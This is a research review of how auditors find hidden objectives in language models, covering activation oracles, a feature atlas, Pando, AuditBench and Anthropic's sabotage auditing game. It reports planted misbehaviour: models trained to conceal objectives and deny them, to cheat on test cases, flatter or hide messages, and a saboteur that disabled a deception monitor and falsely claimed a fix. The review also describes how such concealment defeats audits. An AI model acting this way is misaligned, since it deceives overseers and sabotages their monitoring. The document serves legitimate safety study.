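They then tried the oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that used the model's internals. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) ran the same test with four oracles, which were right between 17% and 65% of the time. The oracles' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. For a model whose secret word was "blue", one oracle gave 100% confidence to both a correct answer and a wrong one. Asking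 the same question twenty times and counting how often the answers agreed was a much better guide. Scoring a list of possible words worked best, but an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list.

An oracle's fluent answer may also tell the auditor little that the transcript doesn't. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case the auditor could have learned the same thing by reading the transcript. If an oracle reports no hidden objective, the model may still have one, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

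### How the atlas works

A sparse autoencoder trained on one model gives an auditor thousands of features without showing which are unusual. Wu and Che address this by comparing the model with others. They took five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo) and built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen. They then treated each omitted model as a new one.

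To build an atlas, the researchers ran the same web text through the four remaining models. A single encoder took in all four sets of activations and produced one list of 65,536 feature strengths, z. Each model had its own decoder, and training minimised the sum of the four reconstruction errors. Feature 60,332 therefore refers to the same thing in all four models, and they need to label it only once.

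To attach a new model, they froze the atlas and fitted one linear decoder D that predicts the new model's activations h from z, using neutral text. The part it fails to predict is the residual:

r = h − Dz.

They then trained a second, smaller sparse autoencoder on r. Dz is meant to capture what the new model shares with the others, leaving what is specific to the new model in r.

In practice, the residual contains much more than the model's peculiarities. The atlas left 31% to 53% of the variation unexplained even in the models used to build it, and 59% in Mistral and 73% in Qwen, which were not used to build it. (Wu and Che report only 12% for a Mistral with a planted objective, but this figure and the 59% may average over the activations differently.) A feature's presence in the residual is therefore weak evidence that it is unique to the model. The opposite error is also possible. If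 all the reference models flattered users, the atlas would absorb that tendency, and a new model that did the same would look normal.

### Six models with a planted objective

Wu and Che wrote three objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles (the circles on circles of Earth-centred astronomy), and slipping in advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They trained each objective into both Mistral and Qwen with a small add-on to the weights, making six altered models. Each model showed its objective on all the audit prompts and none of the matched control prompts.

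For each altered model, they collected residuals from full transcripts, trained the second autoencoder on them, and ranked its features by how much more active they were on audit transcripts than on controls. The top feature was about the planted objective in all six runs, three on each base model. For the dessert brand, the passages that most strongly activated the leading features included "Consider Lunaria Mousse". On Mistral, they also tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for a pair of models.

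| Method | Average rank of the first feature about the objective | Activity on audit transcripts relative to controls, top six features | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and residual | 1 | 5.2 to 21.8 times | 8.5 |
| Crosscoder | 9 | 7.9 to 23.9 times | 10.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 12 | 4.9 to 18.8 times | 9.7 |

The activation ratios are high, but the atlas has the lowest median ratio of the three methods. If the other methods' first relevant feature usually ranked around ninth or twelfth, most of their top six features were about something else and still separated the two sets of transcripts just as sharply. A high ratio shows that a feature correlates with the audit prompts, which may differ from the controls in tone, topic or format as well as in the objective.

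The training text may also partly explain the better ranking. The residual autoencoder learned from 360 transcripts, and in the Mistral dessert case 59% of the token positions came from audit transcripts. The models it was compared with each learned from 400 million tokens, far more than those transcripts could supply, so Lunaria Mousse must have been a tiny part of their training text. Wu and Che attribute the gap to subtracting the atlas, but their comparison does not include an ordinary autoencoder trained on the same 360 transcripts, which would test that explanation.

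### From correlation to suppression

All of this evidence is correlational. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with refusal. A pattern in one layer may reliably predict that a model will refuse, either because the pattern causes the refusal or because something in an earlier layer causes both. In the second case, the pattern still predicts refusal, but altering it would not change whether the model refuses. Similarly, the Lunaria feature might be active only because the model has just written "Lunaria".

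An auditor can distinguish between these explanations by suppressing the suspected pattern, leaving the prompt unchanged, and watching the output. If the behaviour disappears, the edit had an effect, which correlation alone could not have established. Joshi and colleagues caution that this supports a claim about that edit on the tested prompts, not a claim that the auditor has found *the* mechanism or that the edit will work elsewhere.

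Wu and Che combined the top six features into one direction and steered the models away from it at every step while they wrote. Averaged over the six altered models, the planted objective appeared in 100% of answers without steering, 58.8% at a strength of −14, 5% at −15 and none at −16. Steering only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at −64, so the direction matters during writing, whatever it represents.

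That is causal evidence, but the control is weak. Wu and Che report that the rate of the planted objective in the matched control answers stayed at zero throughout. Those answers never contained the objective, so the rate would have stayed at zero even if the intervention had made every answer incoherent. Wu and Che acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic, and call the test "diagnostic rather than polished mitigation".

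Comparing a suspected direction with others of similar size would help. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They tested whether a suspected direction helped altered models predict their training text, then repeated the test with 64 directions taken from ordinary model activity, which had almost no effect.

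Wu and Che used a better control in a separate study of the unaltered Qwen. Its residual contained a group of features about emergency powers, media suspensions and law and order. Pushing against these features lowered the model's refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. It also lowered the share of answers on social issues that took a law-and-order angle from 100% to 42%. Answers to a hundred prompts on mathematics, code, recipes and weather were essentially unaffected. Nobody had planted an objective in this model, so there was no known answer to check the result against. Wu and Che present it as a difference between Qwen and four Western-trained models on those prompts.

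### What the auditor already knew

The planted objectives were hidden only in a loose sense. Wu and Che had prompts that brought out each objective every time and matched prompts that never did. They trained the autoencoder on the resulting transcripts and ranked its features using the contrast between the two sets. An auditor with the same material could have noticed the repeated mentions of mousse by reading a few transcripts.

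The method therefore identifies which internal features go with a given behaviour. Auditors usually start an alignment audit without knowing whether there is a behaviour to explain. Wu and Che also trained residual autoencoders on neutral text, which doesn't require that knowledge, and got 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen. But to find anything in those features, they again chose a topic, politics, and compared political transcripts with neutral ones.

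Minder, Dumas and colleagues show that an auditor can sometimes do without the hint. They measured the average difference in activations between models before and after narrow training, using only the first five tokens of random web text. They then gave an AI investigator words related to that difference and text the model produced when steered with it. The investigator identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 altered models, compared with 39% for an investigator that could only chat with the models but had ten times as many questions.

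This success depended as much on how the models were altered as on the technique. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training, the investigators mostly failed. The researchers suspect that training on a single subject leaves an unnaturally strong trace. Each of Wu and Che's add-ons also taught a single objective, so a goal that emerged from a commercial model's varied training would probably be harder to find.

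### Pando: when the transcript doesn't give it away

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which reading the transcript is not enough to find the hidden objective. They trained 720 copies of a Gemma model with 2 billion weights to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each question listed ten facts about a car for sale, a film or a request that might violate a policy, and the rule depended on one to four of them. For example, a model might approve a car because it was cheap and had leather seats, whatever its colour or horsepower.

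A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts, and a third learned no explanation at all. This design addresses what the team call the elicitation confounder. If a model will explain itself when asked, an auditor with an internal tool may succeed without the tool's help. The team prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information its output carries about the model's answer beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new question already provide.

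In each test, one language model saw ten questions with the audited model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and wrote down a guess at the rule. A second language model used that guess to predict the audited model's answers to 90 new questions. The table shows how often the predictions were correct.

| What the investigator received besides ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | Misleading explanation |
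|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful and slightly hurt results when they were not. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added nothing reliable in any condition. The only tools that helped were gradients and relevance patching, and their gains were modest. Gradients measure how much a small change to each input word would shift the balance between yes and no, and relevance patching refines the same idea. A simple program given only the ten examples and the fact that the rule had the form of a decision tree scored between 76% and 79%. With rules that used four facts, every method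 that relied on a language model scored about 57% to 61%.

Zhong and colleagues also scored each fact's importance with each tool and examined what explained the variation in scores. Whether the fact was part of the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation for relevance patching and 2% for the logit lens. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation came from which fact was being scored. The logit lens scores reflected what the question was about, which the investigator could already see.

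Pando and the atlas study disagree less than their main results suggest. A tool that detects subjects will find Lunaria Mousse, because it is an unusual subject, but a rule about leather seats introduces no new subject, because every question mentions the seats. The autoencoders also differed. Zhong and colleagues used existing Gemma autoencoders, which may have no feature for a rule learned later, while Wu and Che trained theirs on text with many examples of the planted behaviour.

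Pando has its own limits. The models are small, the rules are artificial, and the investigator could not choose its questions. Pando also did not test steering or activation oracles. Still, a hidden objective seems more like Pando's rules than like a brand name, because it determines what a model does with information that is often in plain view.

### What a feature's label proves

A feature's label is a hypothesis about when the feature is active. Researchers can test the label by checking whether it predicts the feature's activity on new text, but Joshi and colleagues point out that passing this test does not establish that the feature has any causal role. Labels for Korznikov and colleagues' partly random features did nearly as well on this kind of test.

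An accurate label on a feature does not identify a goal, even if the feature affects behaviour. Feature 60,332 in one of Wu and Che's atlases has a label about phishing, tracking and other deceptive or harmful requests, and it activates on passages such as "phishing email to steal passwords". A model that helps with phishing and one that refuses both need to recognise such requests, so the label would be the same in both cases.

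Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models trained on harmful advice. It averaged 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant identifying the subject, such as risky finance, and a higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved well on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible. Still, an auditor who learns only that a model was trained on finance doesn't know that it gives people ruinous advice.

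An auditor who finds a feature labelled "Lunaria Mousse" therefore still has to test the model's choices. The tests should check whether the model still brings up the brand when the user is allergic to dairy or asks about the brand's drawbacks, and whether it adds the mousse to a shopping order that nobody will read. If the model favours the brand in all of these cases, and suppressing the feature removes the preference but leaves the rest of the answer intact, the auditor has evidence of an objective and of something inside the model that drives it.

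## Testing audit tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave four teams of people a language model and asked them to find its hidden objective. The researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers in place of human raters during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). In that paper, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited most of these biases. The model also exploited five biases that they had left out of the second stage, which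 suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. After a last round of training, it almost never admitted this when questioned.

An auditing game with human teams is hard to repeat because the players can't forget the answer. AuditBench, a benchmark that Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, uses 56 models rather than one and replaces the teams with an AI agent, so researchers can rerun the same audit with different tools and compare the results.

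### Fourteen behaviours, planted and concealed

Every AuditBench model plays the fictitious assistant PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these resemble objectives because they favour an outcome across many situations. One version tries to make users emotionally attached to it, and another favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy. Others are closer to habits, such as becoming more upbeat as a conversation goes on. Flattery appears in ordinary replies, but some behaviours need a trigger. For example, one version hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when it believes it is writing training data for other models.

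The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which PRISM-4 displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed the behaviour.

When questioned, models trained on transcripts confessed to their hidden behaviours about 9% of the time and those trained on documents about 51%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary from March 2026. The researchers therefore used another AI model to extract confessions, then rewrote the answers to remove the admissions. They trained some models only on the rewritten answers and the others with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also trains a model away from bad examples, in this case the original confessions. KTO reduced the confession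 rates to about 1% and 2%.

Those last two figures come from models that Sheshadri and colleagues have since replaced. About 11% of the KTO training examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply, and some of the resulting models finished their answer and then invented the user's next message. The team found the error when they searched the audit transcripts for behaviour they had not planted. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment, so the current results differ slightly from the March ones. For example, the success rate with chat alone is now 35.5%, down from about 37%.

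A planted behaviour can also be too weak for a fair test. All 56 models display theirs more often than the original Llama does. The team also released versions built on Qwen, a smaller open model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of these against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to display its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the model barely displays its behaviour. AuditBench's main results all come from the Llama models.

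### Tools that work through conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show who is speaking. Training a model not to confess its hidden behaviour mainly affects what it writes as the assistant, so several black-box tools alter the assistant's turn or avoid it.

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply for it. If the reply to a question about goals begins "My real goal is to", a polite denial no longer fits the sentence.

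In user-turn sampling, the auditor ends the text with the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model generates a likely user message. The users it simulates may resemble those in its training conversations, and the model has had less training in hiding things when it writes as the user.

Raw text completion removes the conversation format. The auditor writes the start of a document, such as the heading of an internal memo or the word "Dear", and the model continues it as a base model would.

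All three tools depend on good openings, and a single opening may reveal nothing. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a scaffolded version of each tool. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied openings, following the auditor's hint if there is one. The tool runs them all on the audited model and returns each opening with the resulting text.

The benchmark also includes Petri, an automated tester that expands short scenario descriptions into full conversations. Petri ran 106 standard scenarios several times on each model, and the agent could read the 50 conversations that Petri's judge rated most concerning or bizarre. Five more tools use the model's internals: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. There are 13 set-ups in total, including the baseline of chat alone.

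### The investigator agent

An investigator agent is an AI model given tools and instructions to audit another model on its own. Anthropic had built several by July 2025. One of them, which held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

AuditBench's agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agent is told that PRISM-4 has a planted behaviour and instructed to keep a research log and a file on each suspected behaviour. It gathers clues, ranks its hypotheses, and tests the promising ones by changing one detail at a time. If PRISM-4 praised a poor business plan, the agent might try a good plan, a poor essay and a factual question to see which detail prompted the praise.

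An automatic message prompts the agent to continue, even if the agent is certain it has found the behaviour. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must cut its list to at most ten candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is then given the planted behaviour and judges whether any candidate describes it. A vague description such as "the model is biased" does not count. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set-up, or 11,648 in all.

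### What the agent found

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Audits that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion, without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

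Chat was enough to find behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, including flattery, self-promotion and emotional bonding. The three special sampling methods helped only when a helper model supplied the openings. Petri lowered the agent's average success rate but helped it find some behaviours that chat often missed. For example, the agent identified the version that agrees with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits with Petri, compared with 17 without it.

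The training method mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% of those with KTO. The benchmark has equal numbers of document-trained and transcript-trained models, so the overall success rate of 58.0% implies a rate of about 31% on the transcript-trained ones. The document-trained models had learned from thousands of reports describing PRISM-4's behaviour, and a tool that has the model continue a document can elicit text very like those reports. A flaw that arose by accident would leave no such reports in the training data.

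For transcript-trained models with KTO, the hardest targets in the benchmark, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the agent worse. Nobody knows which of the four kinds of model best resembles a commercial model with a real hidden objective, so relying on the overall average to choose a tool is risky.

The internal tools had mixed results. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on the matching transcript-trained models, and with KTO they were 3 to 4 points worse than chat alone. Some gains were much larger than the average. One model argues against AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific legislation. When auditing its document-trained version, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat,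 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The agent saw autoencoder features about AI governance and criticism of government, then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. Scaffolded text completion and scaffolded prefilling each succeeded in 15 audits, and neither needs access to the model's internals.

### A model that flatters Anthropic's researchers

The version called Contextual Optimism gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An agent that asks it to review a weak research plan without saying it works at Anthropic gets ordinary criticism, and so has no reason to ask again as an Anthropic employee. The agent rarely found this behaviour through chat, and none of the internal tools helped.

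With scaffolded user-turn sampling, the helper model set up a range of conversations and PRISM-4 wrote the next user message in each. Some of the users it imagined worked at Anthropic, including one who wrote, "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". The agent then posed as researchers from Anthropic and from other AI companies, and compared the replies. PRISM-4 was effusive with the Anthropic researcher and normal with the others. With the weaker training against confession, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 audits of the transcript-trained version.

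The agent formed a hypothesis from the imagined users, then tested it by comparing the model's replies to different researchers. A model that flatters everybody would also be enthusiastic towards one Anthropic researcher, but this model replied normally to other researchers, so general flattery doesn't explain the enthusiasm.

It is less clear that this tool would expose favouritism in a commercial model. Half of the conversations used to plant the behaviour were about it, so Anthropic employees were probably far more common in them than among real users. The tool's success with the transcript-trained version is still surprising, because the planting stage trained the model to reproduce only the assistant's messages. The model apparently learned something about its users without direct training to imitate them.

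User-turn sampling did much worse on the rebuilt model from the 2025 game. Before the model was trained not to confess, a user it imagined complained about unnecessary decimal places, a good clue to one of the biases the model exploited. After that training, the imagined users asked generic questions such as "What is your purpose?" Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found that the technique then revealed almost nothing, although it had produced useful information in 1.2% of samples from the original model.

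### Why good evidence doesn't lead to the right answer

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool without the agent. A judge who knew the planted behaviour read the tool's output and decided whether it would help someone find that behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found three causes for it.

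The agent underuses good tools. In two thirds of audits where raw text completion was available without a helper model, the agent never tried it. Among the document-trained models, the agent found only about 15% of the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brought out. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that PRISM-4 would probably have written anyway.

Misleading output is another cause. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with Petri summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which was not among the planted behaviours. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for sabotage, so they were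 a poor match for a benchmark about flattery and made-up citations.

The agent also struggles to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One PRISM-4 version cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Petri's summaries described another version's growing enthusiasm, which the agent mistook for sycophancy.

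Such evidence can be indirect. In the rebuilt model from the 2025 game, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found one feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases, including needless decimals, film recommendations and encouragement to vote. The feature was also active on the documents about reward models, so someone who knew the model's hidden goal could see the connection. In ordinary text, however, it responds mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects. An auditor with only that description would be unlikely to guess that the model was trying to get high ratings from a reward model. The researchers say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team in the game.

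The size of the gap depends on the investigator as well as the tools. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might try more approaches or draw better conclusions from the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Ten guesses and no clean models

An audit can count as a success even if most of its conclusions are wrong. The instructions encourage the agent to submit close to ten candidates and to keep those it is less sure of. If it submitted ten every time and one was right in 58% of audits, only about 6% of its candidates would match the planted behaviour. Some of the others could be real quirks that the researchers did not remove from the original Llama, but a developer would still have to check a long list.

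With ten guesses, an agent could also identify a hidden behaviour by luck. Sycophancy, self-promotion and political bias are common worries about AI, so an agent could list them without contacting PRISM-4. To estimate how much luck contributes, researchers could run an agent that has no access to the model and score its ten guesses in the same way.

The larger problem is that every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour and the agent knows it, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Because there are no clean models, the score can't include a false-alarm rate.

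*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) provides some evidence on false alarms. In it, an AI auditor reads a sample of a model's answers and either describes a hidden behaviour or concludes that there is none. When the auditor read answers from the original Llama model, which had no planted behaviour, it correctly reported no hidden behaviour in 49% of samples under one prompt and 53% under another. It rarely did so when the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals. This auditor could not run follow-up tests, so it may raise more false alarms than AuditBench's agent would.

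Such a false-positive rate would make a positive finding almost worthless. Suppose 10% of models had a hidden behaviour, and an audit flagged 58% of those and half of the clean ones. A positive finding would then raise the probability that a model had a hidden behaviour from 10% to only about 11%. The two rates come from different auditors, so this is only an illustration. Anthropic's test of its own audit process did include clean models, and *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports no false alarms, but the test included only two clean models.

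A recent method might help auditors test the candidates on such a list. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave a chat model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, containing a secret desire to harm the user. The prompt also told it to behave helpfully because there was no opportunity to do harm. Amram filtered out any answer that looked suspicious. A base model then scored each remaining answer x twice, once after a description of a secretly harmful assistant (A) and once after a neutral description (B):

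Λ(x) = log P(x | A) − log P(x | B).

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the Sydney example, and adding it up over many answers combines their evidence. With 30 answers, the total distinguished the secretly harmful model from one without the secret prompt with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When asked directly which prompt had produced the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the model that wrote them scored 0.36.

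The experiment includes a comparison with a clean model, which AuditBench lacks. However, the secret came from a prompt rather than from training, and the description given to the base model closely followed that prompt's wording. The method also only scores hypotheses, so it can't supply the right one if the agent has missed it. It also doesn't show that the model has an objective that would affect anyone. On questions that gave the model a chance to do harm, a judge rated its answers harmful no more often than those of a model without the secret prompt.

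### Are planted behaviours too artificial?

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than a model whose flaws emerged from ordinary training. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) criticise model organisms more broadly. They argue that a model organism should display its planted behaviour, keep the original model's abilities, and produce text and internal activity that look natural, but that researchers have mainly trained them for the first of these aims alone. If training has damaged the model, an audit tool may succeed or fail because of the damage.

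In a retest, 80 of the Pando models, which answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, had 86% of the original model's chat quality. A judge could also easily distinguish their written reasoning from the original model's, and they scored 47% on a scale where 100% means indistinguishable. One model, trained to give one-word answers, could not produce an explanation when asked for one. An auditor might mistake this lost ability for concealment. Retraining the models with direct preference optimisation restored much of what they had lost.

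The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most of their general ability. This is only a correlation, but the lens may have failed in the Pando experiments partly because the models were damaged.

Wang and colleagues found no consistent link between damage to a model and how easily its planted behaviour could be found, so researchers cannot simply adjust their results for damage. They trained medical models with planted biases, such as favouring low doses for Asian patients or diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, and used a refined version of the logit lens to look for words related to each bias. The lens revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality.

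They list AuditBench among the benchmarks that measure only how often a model displays its planted behaviour. In the current version, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested three of the retrained models on following instructions and found that they kept 95% of the original's performance on average. The models sometimes wandered off topic or invented facts about themselves. The 95% result suggests that retraining did not severely damage these models, but it covers only three of the 56 and doesn't show whether their reasoning looks natural.

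How a behaviour is trained into a model affects how easily auditors can find it, even when the behaviour is equally strong. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. They also trained student models on these models' answers. An activation oracle identified the quirk 41% of the time in the original models and 16% in the students. The quirk was also usually hard to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal preference training, which is closer to how an accidental flaw would arise.

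Some researchers mix ordinary text into the training data to make a planted behaviour more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues found this unreliable. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and had little effect in four. Their models have only about a billion weights, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

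AuditBench planted all of its behaviours after the original model's training was complete, so its results probably overstate how well internal tools work. Szablewski and colleagues did not test whether its results for prefilling and text completion are also too optimistic.

### Secrets nobody planted for research

Auditors can also practise on models that conceal information for reasons unrelated to research. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used models from Chinese developers, who train them to censor politically sensitive subjects. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models may refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods. They occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the information.

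The researchers chose 90 questions that Qwen3-32B often answered falsely and compiled more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against. They then tested ways of getting two Qwen models to answer truthfully.

Prefilling and raw text completion both worked well. For text completion, the researchers wrote the start of a document about a censored AI that evades a question, followed by a commentary that introduces an unbiased AI's answer. The model continued the document and often supplied the facts it normally withheld. Putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions into the prompt also helped. Unrelated everyday chat had much the same effect, so this technique may work mainly by weakening the model's habit of refusing.

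Training on general honesty made the largest difference for the smaller model. The share of true facts it revealed over ten attempts at each question rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples did not mention the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model itself. Text completion and the 16 examples also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no technique removed all the falsehoods.

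User-turn sampling, which had reliably exposed Contextual Optimism, produced less honest answers than ordinary questioning. The smaller model tended to stop before it had produced anything useful, while the larger one finished the user's message and then wrote the assistant's censored reply. The technique has succeeded on some AuditBench models but failed on both the rebuilt 2025 model and the Qwen models, so finding nothing with it is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

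These results partly answer the objection about artificial models. Prefilling and text completion can recover information that a developer trained a widely used model to suppress, without access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders again added little, because most of the features they found were tied to particular words in the text. Casademunt and colleagues also found that the models were good at spotting their own false answers when a prompt attributed those answers to another model. That could help an auditor who has no list of true facts.

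However, recovering suppressed facts is easier than finding an unknown objective. Casademunt and colleagues knew which subjects the models censored and what the true answers were, whereas AuditBench's agent had to work out that it should mention Anthropic.

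## Anthropic's test of its own pre-release audit

AuditBench has no clean models, and an AI agent does all the investigating. When Anthropic audits a new Claude model before release, a researcher also reads the evidence and decides what it means. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues tested a lighter version of that process in a blind auditing game with five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The human auditor classified all five correctly, but the automated report alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

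Anthropic uses its existing models to write research code, generate training data, monitor other AI agents and help assess new models. A model that aimed to harm the company could plant errors in any of this work and make the next model less safe. Anthropic's public argument that this is unlikely rests partly on its audits, so it matters how often those audits would miss such a model.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

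All five models came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra training on Anthropic's internal knowledge, so that it could recognise the company's code. That version was one of the two benign models. The team made the other by training that version further on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have.

To make the saboteurs, the team gave the starting model real requests from inside Anthropic, along with secret instructions to sabotage the work. The model planned in a private scratchpad, then replied. The team deleted the instructions and the scratchpad and trained the saboteurs on the ordinary requests and harmful replies that remained. The training data also included normal replies to requests that had nothing to do with Anthropic.

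Two of the saboteurs were trained with instructions to introduce flaws that nobody would notice. One of them was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing serious safety violations there. The third saboteur was trained with instructions to do as much damage as possible. In one of its training examples, the model is supposed to tidy some code but deletes a directory of test data.

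Two of the saboteurs were trained only on coding requests, but they also gave worse answers to staff questions about Anthropic's work. This is some evidence that they favoured an outcome across situations and had not just learned a habit tied to one kind of request. All three saboteurs also sometimes sabotaged coding work for outside users when it came in a familiar format, though the two subtle ones did so blatantly in fewer than 1% of the replies the team sampled. This made the auditor's task easier, because a test could trigger the sabotage without imitating Anthropic's own systems.

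### How Petri stages a test

Most of the evidence came from Petri, the automated tester that also supplied some of AuditBench's conversations. Anthropic released it in October 2025. A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a short, plain-language description of what to investigate. An auditor model turns the seed into a plan, writes the target model's system prompt and invents tools for it to use. The auditor then writes the users' messages and makes up what the target sees after running a command or opening a file. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, or prefill the target's reply. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy.

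In one of the game's transcripts, an employee reported that a service for monitoring AI outputs kept running out of memory and crashing. The most destructive saboteur edited the functions that load the patterns for spotting deception and self-preservation so they returned empty lists, then said the service was fixed.

Researchers can also use Petri to test explanations for a model's behavior. In a pilot with 14 models, Anthropic found that some tried to expose wrongdoing at the fictional companies where they worked. The researchers then changed the supposed wrongdoing to something harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Some models still tried to report it, which a high average score for whistleblowing would not have shown. A goal of preventing harm doesn't explain these attempts well, and Anthropic suspects that the models were partly following the pattern of a familiar story.

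Petri's scores are hard to interpret on their own because they depend on how many seeds give a model an opportunity to misbehave, a proportion that Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) calls largely arbitrary. A score of 0.2 for deception, for example, doesn't mean a model deceives people a fifth of the time. *Petri 2.0* advises comparing models with one another.

For the game, Treutlein and colleagues ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri with the settings of a real pre-release audit. They used about 700 seeds and generated about 2,100 transcripts, three per seed.

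### Two hours of reading

The human auditor was Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits. He had two hours to judge the five models. He gave each saboteur a probability above 97% of trying to sabotage Anthropic and said he "would try hard to block broad deployment". He gave each benign model a probability below 50%.

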